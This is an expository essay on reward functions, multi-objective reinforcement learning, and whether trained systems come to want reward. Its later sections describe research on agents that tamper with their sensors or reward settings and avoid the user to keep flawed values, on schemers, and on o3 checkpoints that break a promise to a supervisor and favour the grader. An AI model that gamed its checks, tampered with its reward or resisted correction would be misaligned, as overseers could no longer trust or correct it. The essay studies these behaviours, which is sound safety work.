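Letting values leave some pairs of options unranked doesn't remove the difficulty either. Binder considers such values and assumes that when only one value ranks a pair, the person follows that ranking. Suppose loyalty ranks w above x and y above z, honesty ranks x above y and z above w, and there are no other rankings. The person must then prefer w to x, x to y, y to z, and z to w, so the preferences again form a circle.

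Binder solves this by requiring some consistency among the values. If one value ranks x above y and one ranks y above z, at least one must rank x above z. A person can then prefer one option to another whenever at least one value ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. The resulting preferences are transitive and no value is a dictator, but they may leave many pairs of options unranked. If Hannah followed this rule, she would prefer all three of her plans to a month of flu and would have no preference among A, B and C.

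## Can a single reward signal express every goal?

Hannah can work out over the month how much her sister's rest matters to her. People who train a machine by reinforcement learning usually have to decide how much each goal matters before training starts, because the machine learns from a single number.

Suppose a family owns a robot that cooks either rice or pasta for each lunch and dinner. Lunch and dinner are the robot's two states, and rice and pasta are its two actions. After each action, the robot receives a reward and moves to the next state, which here is always the other meal, whatever it cooked. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. The training algorithm tries different actions and changes the policy to increase the reward.

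Later rewards usually count for less. If the robot receives r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every meal for ever is worth 10. A policy's value is its expected total. In the standard framework, the Markov decision process, the reward at each step depends only on what is happening at that step and not on anything earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

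The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This is called the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains its importance by pairing it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

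### The dispute of 2021

Silver, Singh, Sutton and a colleague went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. They imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to learn to classify pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

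In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues did not think that multiple objectives were an obstacle. They wrote, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote in their reply, that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Some researchers treat problems with several objectives separately, but Silver and colleagues expected a solution to the general problem to cover the special cases.

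Vamplew and colleagues agreed that an agent could acquire knowledge, or learn to imitate, by maximising one number. But they thought a single reward was a special case of multiple rewards, not the reverse as Silver and colleagues had claimed, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also objected that an agent maximising a weighted sum would never choose certain compromises, such as Hannah's plan to do some writing at her sister's house.

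Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also worry about the pebble collector in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that causes a disaster by pursuing a trivial goal without limit. They think a designer would also want the pebble collector to be safe, obey the law and respect social norms, and that these objectives will sometimes conflict. They recall Sutton telling them after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

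A defender of single rewards can reply that the reward need not be a weighted sum. The trainer could record how well the agent does on each objective, apply any formula to the results, and give the agent the answer as its reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible but describe its drawbacks. Suppose the designer wants a delivery robot to be as fast as possible provided that its safety score reaches some threshold. The score may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so the trainer can't calculate the reward until the delivery is over. Until then the robot receives only rewards of zero, which slows learning. The robot also needs to know its scores so far to choose well.

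A reward calculated this way also can't represent a rule about averages, such as a minimum for the average safety score over many deliveries. (Hannah faced the same distinction when she could take the lower of her two scores before or after averaging.) So whether one number is enough depends on what the designer wants and how much of the past the reward can take into account.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

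Suppose the family wants different dishes at lunch and dinner, but doesn't mind which comes first. Pasta then rice and rice then pasta are both acceptable policies, but the two policies that repeat a dish are not. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues used an example of this form, with unnamed states and actions, to prove that Markov rewards cannot express some goals.

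Start with lunch, and let a(rice) and a(pasta) be the rewards for making each dish at lunch, and b(rice) and b(pasta) the rewards at dinner. Lunches come at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so their total weight is L = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²). The total weight of the dinners is D = γ/(1 − γ²). The values of the four policies are

- V(pasta, rice) = L × a(pasta) + D × b(rice)
- V(rice, pasta) = L × a(rice) + D × b(pasta)
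- V(pasta, pasta) = L × a(pasta) + D × b(pasta)
- V(rice, rice) = L × a(rice) + D × b(rice)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(pasta, rice) + V(rice, pasta) = V(pasta, pasta) + V(rice, rice).

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way, whatever the discount factor.

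The proof assumes that the robot's cooking doesn't affect which meal comes next, but Abel and colleagues found that dropping this assumption doesn't help. Suppose making pasta at lunch caused the robot to skip dinner and go straight to the next lunch. A robot that always made pasta at lunch would then never reach dinner, so its choice for dinner could not affect its reward. The policies "pasta, rice" and "pasta, pasta" would therefore have the same value, although the family accepts only one of them.

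Such goals are not rare. Another is for an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly all the variations, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets with more varied policies were less likely to have one.

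They also showed that an efficient algorithm can find a suitable Markov reward for a given environment or establish that none exists. The designer needs to know the environment, though. A goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both.

#### Rewarding just one acceptable policy

The family could choose pasta for lunch and rice for dinner, and reward the robot for making them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that takes a fixed action in each state is the best policy under some Markov reward. If expressing a goal only means making such a policy the best, Markov rewards can express every goal of that kind.

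Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, requiring the reward to rank all policies as the designer does. They argue that training in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others also matters. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each pasta lunch and each rice dinner, with γ at 0.9. The family's chosen policy is then worth 10, and making pasta twice a day is worth 5.26. The reverse order, rice and then pasta, is worth 0, although the family would like it just as much as their chosen policy. A robot that had learned the reverse order would therefore get more reward by switching to pasta twice a day, which the family doesn't want.

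#### Letting the reward depend on the past

The family can solve the problem by rewarding the robot at dinner if the dish differs from the one it made at lunch. The proof no longer applies, because the reward for a rice dinner now depends on what came before it. The two schemes give these values:

| Lunch, dinner | Acceptable? | 1 for each pasta lunch and each rice dinner | 1 for each dinner that differs from lunch |
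|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, rice | Yes | 10 | 4.74 |
| Rice, pasta | Yes | 0 | 4.74 |
| Pasta, pasta | No | 5.26 | 0 |
| Rice, rice | No | 4.74 | 0 |

The same reward becomes a Markov reward if we split the dinner state into "dinner after rice" and "dinner after pasta". *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds such states automatically. The designer writes formulas that specify when the agent should get a reward, using a temporal logic (a formal language for describing when things happen), and the algorithm constructs the extra states from these formulas.

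But the number of states can grow quickly. A rule that depends on the exact sequence of the last ten meals may require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each state. The robot then has much more to learn, which Abel and colleagues give as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

### Which goals have a reward?

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the preferences do.

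A reward is then easy to find if it can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. If the utility goes from 0 to 3, then to 2, then to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to the final utility of 7. However, calculating these rewards may require a memory of everything that has happened, and perhaps no real agent or trainer has one.

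For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be any single step, and let A and B be any two ways of continuing. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They state it as indifference between two lotteries, but in terms of utility it says that

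u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

To see why this gives a Markov reward, let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

The utility of a history is therefore the utility of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. So u(t) can serve as the reward for step t, and γ(t) as the discount. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that a goal with a Markov reward of this kind satisfies all five axioms.

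The family's goal violates the fifth axiom. Let A be a pasta dinner and B a rice dinner. After a rice lunch the family prefers A, so u(A) − u(B) has to be positive. After a pasta lunch they prefer B, so the same difference has to be negative. The agent in the previous section that discounted play faster than work also violates the axiom, which allows only one discount factor for each step.

So the hypothesis holds only for goals that satisfy the axioms, and people can still disagree about whether every reasonable goal does. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. If a walk on the beach and a breakfast can also be compared only in particular respects, a designer who writes a reward function for them still has to rank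 them overall.

### Several objectives and one reward

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who has a separate Markov reward for each objective and ranks policies by the expected total of each reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but needs its own proof, because an agent's policies may not be able to produce every lottery that theorem assumes.

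Most rules fail this test. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from trivial cases, no single Markov reward can reproduce any of the following:

- giving one objective absolute priority over the next
- ranking policies by whichever objective they do worst on
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
- maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum

Suppose an agent can collect either an apple or a pear at each step, and the designer wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. The best next choice depends on what the agent already has. A Markov reward can't take this into account, but a reward calculated from the final totals can. If the designer instead ranks policies by the smaller of the two *expected* totals, no reward can express the ranking, even one that depends on the whole history. This is because the ranking violates the independence axiom, which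 any ranking by expected sum of rewards satisfies.

This distinction also applies to Silver and colleagues' claim about risk. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has a higher average. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards can't express the usual kinds of risk aversion. But if the reward can depend on the past, the trainer can give the agent a single reward at the end, equal to the square root of its total. The reliable policy then averages about 2.24 and the other about 1.66. Silver and colleagues were therefore right that one number can represent this kind of caution, but that number can't always be a Markov reward.

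Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which are instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent may obey this without ever going back. A designer who knew every path could reward the agent for staying in places that have a way back, but the reward would be wrong as soon as somebody blocked a path. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't express modal tasks.

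### Hunger, thirst and survival

Vamplew and colleagues also appealed to biology. Evolution may favour only reproductive success, but the animals it produces have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues concluded that no single reward could combine drives with such different timescales.

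Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also criticize the reward hypothesis, but they don't think having several drives is enough to refute it. In homeostatic theories of motivation, each drive has a setpoint, such as a healthy level of water in the body, and the animal gets a reward for moving closer to it. One formula can cover all the drives. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. Adding the squares of these shortfalls gives a total need of 9 + 1 = 10. A drink that supplies one unit of water reduces the total to 4 + 1 = 5, for a reward of 5, while a meal that supplies one unit of food reduces it to 9, for a reward of 1, so the animal does better to drink first. After two drinks it is equally short of both, and a meal brings the same reward as a drink.

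In this example, the relative importance of food and water changes with the condition of the animal's body. A Markov reward can capture this change if the state includes the condition of the body. A difference in urgency between pain and hunger is therefore not a reason to use two rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon think the difficulty comes from the *form* of some drives. Leaving certain physiological limits is fatal, so they argue that many drives are requirements to satisfy and not quantities to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose a bird can feed in an open field, feed in a hedge or stay in its nest:

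| Option | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 10 | 4% |
| Hedge | 4 | 1% |
| Nest | 0 | 0% |

The bird gathers as much food as it can while keeping its expected risk to 2% or less. It chooses the hedge over the field because the field's risk exceeds that limit. Now suppose that it will spend a random half of its days in the nest whichever it chooses. The field then yields 5 units of food on average at a risk of 2%, and the hedge yields 2 units at a risk of 0.5%, so the bird chooses the field. Mixing both options with the nest has reversed its preference, which violates independence.

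The bird's best policy overall is to choose at random each day, with a one-third chance of the field and a two-thirds chance of the hedge. This yields 6 units of food at a risk of 2%. No reward makes this policy better than all the others. If each percentage point of risk offsets less than 2 units of food in the reward, the bird should always go to the field. If it offsets a little more than 2, the bird should always go to the hedge. At exactly 2, the field, the hedge and every mixture of them are equally good.

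This establishes that a single reward cannot express a limit on *expected* risk. It is less clear that animals have such limits. An animal dies when its actual temperature, rather than its expected temperature, is too high. We can represent that fatal limit by assigning a low utility to every history in which the animal dies, which satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Hamidi and Deacon would need to show that animals limit their average risk as the bird does, rather than simply treating death as a very bad outcome.

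They also argue that the completeness axiom fails for evolution, since nothing ranks grass above grasshoppers or the reverse. That seems right, but no grasshopper has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass, so its own preferences might still be complete.

They cite findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals instead of one uniform reward, and that artificial agents made up of competing "selves" do better than single-reward agents in complex, changing environments. These findings suggest that keeping objectives separate can help an agent learn, but a single number might still express what the agent is learning to do. Similarly, a company that keeps separate accounts for each shop may still be trying to maximise its total profit.

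### Reward as a notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They propose treating reward as a notation, like the words of a language, whose meaning is a preference between policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way, so doubling every reward changes the notation but not the goal.

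Changes to a reward signal that look harmless can alter the goal it expresses. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and tries to stay motivated by beating the previous day's time. If she gets a point for every improvement and loses nothing for getting slower, she can earn the most points by alternating between slow days and fast ones. To avoid this, she has to lose as much for getting slower as she gains for getting faster.

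Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the general rule in 1999. The designer can choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a long run, what each step adds for its next state cancels what the following step subtracts for the same state. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change.

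Abel and Ho also explain why an agent with several goals has to combine the goals rather than the behaviour. Suppose a rat wants a large piece of cheese straight ahead and a small piece to one side. It curves to that side on its way to the large piece. If the small piece is on the other side, it curves the other way. When there are small pieces on both sides, averaging the two routes would take the rat straight to the large piece, and it would miss both small ones. If it combines its goals first and then plans a route, it can get all three.

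On this view, the theorems about reward compare the expressive power of different notations. Markov reward is a limited notation that makes good policies relatively easy to compute, while others can express more but may be harder to use. A single reward also doesn't imply that the designer has only one desire, any more than a single utility function does. (Whether the trained system wants the reward is a separate question again.)

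### What designers can use instead

#### Vector rewards

A designer can give the agent a separate number for each objective and a function for combining them. The agent still compares its options by a single number, but it calculates that number itself and can track each objective separately. Vamplew and colleagues think this would help the agent adapt to changes in the law or in people's values. The agent could learn good policies for many possible combining functions in advance, then switch between them when people's priorities change. It could also explain a choice by reporting, for example, that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting somebody.

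They acknowledge that this generally takes more computing power, especially with many objectives. The field was also small when they wrote, with less than 1% of reinforcement learning research, so its algorithms were less well developed. Someone also still has to choose the function that combines the objectives, or pick from a set of policies.

Another approach is to learn the list of rewards from people's judgements. Engineers often train a system by showing people two examples of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual method assumes that people can always answer, and engineers commonly discard the cases where they can't. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that one example is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The last answer is useful because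 it suggests that each example is better on a different objective.

This approach makes learning harder. Suppose the objectives are speed and safety, and one car is much faster while the other is much safer. The model should predict the answer "incomparable" whether people see the faster car first or the safer one. Halfway between these two cases, the cars are equal in both speed and safety, and the model should predict "equally good". The model's error on the answer "incomparable" therefore has to be low in both cases and higher halfway between them. Drago and colleagues prove that this happens in every model with these properties. As a result, an algorithm that improves its predictions in small steps may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. There is also usually no single best policy, and the designer has to know the number of objectives in advance.

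#### Constraints

A designer can instead maximise one reward and set limits on others. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, thinks more often than not the easiest way to specify the problems we want to solve is with several objectives. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that limits alone can solve the example that a single Markov reward could not. Applied to the robot cook, his solution limits the discounted total of pasta meals, with γ at 0.9 as before, to between 2 and 8. The total is 5.26 if the robot makes pasta only at lunch and 4.74 if only at dinner, so both acceptable policies pass. It is 10 if the robot always makes pasta and 0 if it never does, so both unacceptable policies fail.

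Miura proves that this works for any division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, as long as each policy takes a fixed action in each state and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one in the states they reach. The number of limits needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies, but that number can be very large, since even ten states with two actions in each allow 1,024 policies.

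Limits on expected totals can also allow policies the designer didn't think of. If the robot tosses a coin before every meal, its expected total of pasta meals is 5, which is within the limits. But it will make the same dish twice on about half the days.

#### Written priorities

A list of priorities, such as safety first and then speed, means the designer doesn't have to choose weights. Abel and Ho classify such lists as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming, the standard method of computing a good policy, which works back from later steps to earlier ones. They classify constraints as also more expressive than Markov rewards, but compatible with dynamic programming.

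An absolute priority may also leave the lower objectives with almost no influence. Two policies will rarely have exactly the same safety score, so speed will hardly ever decide between them. The designer might therefore treat safety scores within one point of each other as equal, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose three policies have safety scores of 100, 99.2 and 98.4, and each is faster than the one before. The second beats the first on speed, the third beats the second on speed, and the first beats the third on safety. A fixed minimum safety score would avoid the circle, but it would replace the priority with a constraint.

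## Does a system trained on reward come to want reward?

Designers who have chosen a reward know what number the training algorithm will try to increase, but not what the trained system will aim at. Suppose engineers train a robot to carry diamonds into a vault, and score it by the number of diamonds a camera detects there. The score is only a number used in training, while the engineers care about how many diamonds are actually in the vault, which a utility function over states of the world could represent. The trained robot might aim at a high score, at diamonds in the vault, or at something else, such as moving shiny objects into dark places. Even if the reward hypothesis is true and one number can express everything the engineers want, it doesn't follow that the robot will want to increase that number.

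### An agent that can alter its own sensor

One way to approach the question is to assume that an agent maximises a particular quantity and work out what it would do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds onto the lens. With some invented numbers, it might be choosing between these plans:

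| Plan | Diamonds delivered | Diamonds the camera will show |
|---|---|---|
| Push diamonds to the goal area | 6 | 6 |
| Stick pictures on the lens | 0 | 20 |

If the agent values future camera readings, it will choose the pictures, because 20 is more than 6. If it instead values the number of diamonds delivered, which it predicts for each plan using its model of the world, it will push diamonds. Both agents can predict both columns of the table correctly. The second agent knows that the pictures would make the camera show 20 diamonds, but its utility function gives that fact no value, so it has no reason to alter the camera.

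Researchers often call this kind of tampering "wireheading", after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves so often that they neglected to eat and sleep.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out when an agent would tamper if it wasn't sure that it could. They call any mechanism that lets an agent change its own observations a "delusion box". Let p be the probability the agent gives to there being such a box, and suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least p × 1. If it doesn't, and the reward for honest work averages r in a world that contains a box, it can expect at most pr + (1 − p). It will therefore use the box once

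p > pr + (1 − p), which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r).

The agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists when honest work earns a reward of 0.5, and about 91% sure when it earns 0.9. Increasing the reward for honest work raises the threshold, but an agent that explores enough can still pass it unless that reward is at its maximum.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent judges by its observations whether it has met the goal. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will use the box to produce whatever observations count as success, if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the agents they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from data it has made up. They suggest that this might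 be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, although such an agent would have no interest in carrying out tasks for people.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, concluded that agents built to maximise expected reward would often pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed "value learners", which maximise a utility function they don't know at the start. The designer specifies what counts as evidence about that function. Such an agent might think it 70% likely that people want diamonds and 30% likely that they want rocks, and choose the plan with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities.

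### Valuing the world through a model of it

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should learn a model of its environment and calculate its utility from that model. He takes his own concern for his dogs as a guide. The dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, judging by a mental model he built from past observations. Because he cares about the dogs, he wants to keep the model accurate and has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

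Hibbard gives an example in which an agent's sensor shows a true-or-false value, and the agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the value at the next step. The value can change only once every four steps, and whether it does is random. By watching its sensor, the agent can be certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the value and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone. Hibbard shows this for two simple environments but doesn't prove it for agents in general. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing more from watching its sensor.

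An agent might instead tamper with the function that calculates its reward. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, two stored settings determine how much each rock and diamond is worth. The agent can switch either setting between −1 and 1 by stepping on a particular square. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, but a user will correct them if the agent passes by.

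Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state s under settings θ, and let k be the present moment. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future times t, so it can gain by changing the future settings θₜ. In the example, it sets both settings to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike. An alternative agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), scoring every future state under the present settings. The present settings are already fixed, so this agent can increase its sum only by bringing about states that score higher under them.

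The agent may still care what settings it has later, because they will affect what it does. If it takes this into account, it will avoid the user, protect its mistaken settings and go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can be kept from doing this if it plans as though it would always act on its present settings, even though those settings will change. It then has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the settings, so it ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its settings from accidents.

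These results depend on assumptions about the settings. One is that other agents cannot read them, since an agent might otherwise change its own settings to persuade the others that it will cooperate. Another is that the agent calculates its reward from the state of the world alone, giving no value to the settings themselves.

#### What the second design still needs

An agent that values states of the world needs an accurate model of it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether it has brought about what it values. If no observation could distinguish a real diamond from a glass one, the agent has no reason to distinguish them in its model.

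The utility function must also pick out the right things in a model that the agent has learned. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To use it, the agent has to find whatever represents Smith and his health in its model. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the second.

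Finally, the function has to be the right one, as the agent that protects its preference for rocks shows. Everitt and colleagues say their designs don't solve this problem. A value learner can correct an initial mistake, but it needs a good account of what counts as evidence, and it may go too far to get it. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user.

### What training does to a learned system

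All these agents maximise a quantity that their designers wrote down. Nobody writes an aim into a language model this way. The training algorithm uses the score to strengthen whatever computations led to high-scoring actions, but the system need not represent the score.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system's habits of thought and need not become its goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) repeats his example of a robot that learns to pick up rubbish. Training might strengthen a rule in the robot's network that moves the arm whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its view. Following the rule earns reward, but the rule itself doesn't refer to reward. The girl who practised the piano for sweets and came to love the music is similar, except that she wanted the sweets at first, whereas the robot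 may never have wanted reward.

Turner's argument shows that a system can get a great deal of reward without wanting any, but it leaves open whether a particular system wants it. Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict what systems will want by asking which motives cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen those same motives. Suppose a coding agent gets a point for each automatic test its program passes, and one of the tests is wrong, because it expects 8 when the correct answer is 7. An agent that wanted only to do what its developers intended would write a correct program and lose a point. Mallen and Shlegeris describe several kinds of motive that would lead an agent to return 8 and get full marks:

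- It may seek reward, or seek influence over how the AI behaves after training, which reward helps it to get. They call agents of both sorts "fitness-seekers".
- It may have a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and want training to preserve it so that it can pursue the goal later. They call such an agent a "schemer".
- It may have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as one for passing tests and another for writing what a grading model likes. They call this a "kludge".

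These agents could behave identically throughout training. To tell some of them apart, developers can separate things that normally go together, as Batson did when studying motives for helping. They might credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something openly harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. An influence-seeker or a schemer would have reason to refuse, since accepting could make it lose its influence. An agent with a patchwork of drives might do either, depending on which drives the offer triggered.

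Mallen and Shlegeris think training on varied tasks should favour more general motives, because an agent with a patchwork of drives may have none that suits a new kind of task, whereas a reward-seeker can ask what will score well. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each may be enough. Schemers could have a vast number of different long-term goals, which also makes a schemer a more likely result of training. But a schemer has to work out why a high score serves its goal, and training may favour agents that skip this step.

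Training also doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. Many models probably finish training without trying some of the available exploits, so the motives their developers intended may survive even though others would have scored better. An agent penalised early for a crude exploit might never discover a subtler one that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model will not predict motives well if such accidents matter a great deal.

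### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether some language models act on their beliefs about what their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The researchers accept Turner's point that a model can score well without thinking about reward, so they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions.

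A desire for reward is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developers want. It is also hard to test by describing a grader in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals, that described what various authorities preferred. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the models had no examples to imitate.

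They trained one copy of each model on claims that the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse claims. If the first copy then wrote comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences and zero for one that ignored both.

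The documents had to put two authorities in conflict because models otherwise assumed that the two agreed. In an early trial, the researchers gave a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the method's absolute results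 less trustworthy than its comparisons between models.

#### OpenAI's o3

The researchers then studied four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although we would expect them to have grown too if the later checkpoints had merely been better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

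Preferences about coding style are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. They trained copies of the early and late checkpoints on documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

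| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The rates in the top row were higher at both checkpoints, which means the models followed the grader rather than the leadership. The gap was 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one. The researchers found a similar difference between the checkpoints on a task that gave the models an incentive to falsify a report to regulators.

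The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. But it mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both checkpoints somewhat more inclined to be honest.

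#### Models trained to exploit their graders

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to this version and to the original. For the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. A similar comparison using Kimi K2.5 found an increase from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than editing tests.

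#### How far the results reach

The experiments count against the idea that the late o3 checkpoint had only habits that ignored its grader, since changing its beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. They are consistent with Turner's claim that training need not have this result. They don't show whether the checkpoint wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The rates in the table could come from a reward-seeker, a schemer, or an agent with a mix of drives, one of which was to satisfy graders on coding tasks.

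Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a trait that a model has in particular contexts. A model might think about graders when it writes code and about users when it chats. Most of their tasks were short programming exercises, and the evidence that the trait grows during training comes from a single run. The largest effects appeared in o3 checkpoints that OpenAI did not release and in models that Redwood made for research, not in products that people use. But the original gpt-oss-120b, which is publicly available, also favoured the grader in the Python comparison.

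### Wanting reward and wanting one's own good

Suppose a system does want reward for its own sake. By Butler's distinction, this is still a desire for an external thing, like a miser's desire for riches he never means to spend. The system wants a certain number, or a grader's approval, and neither has to be good for it. The rats with electrodes in their brains kept pressing the button at the expense of food and sleep, which they would hardly have done out of a steady regard for their own good.

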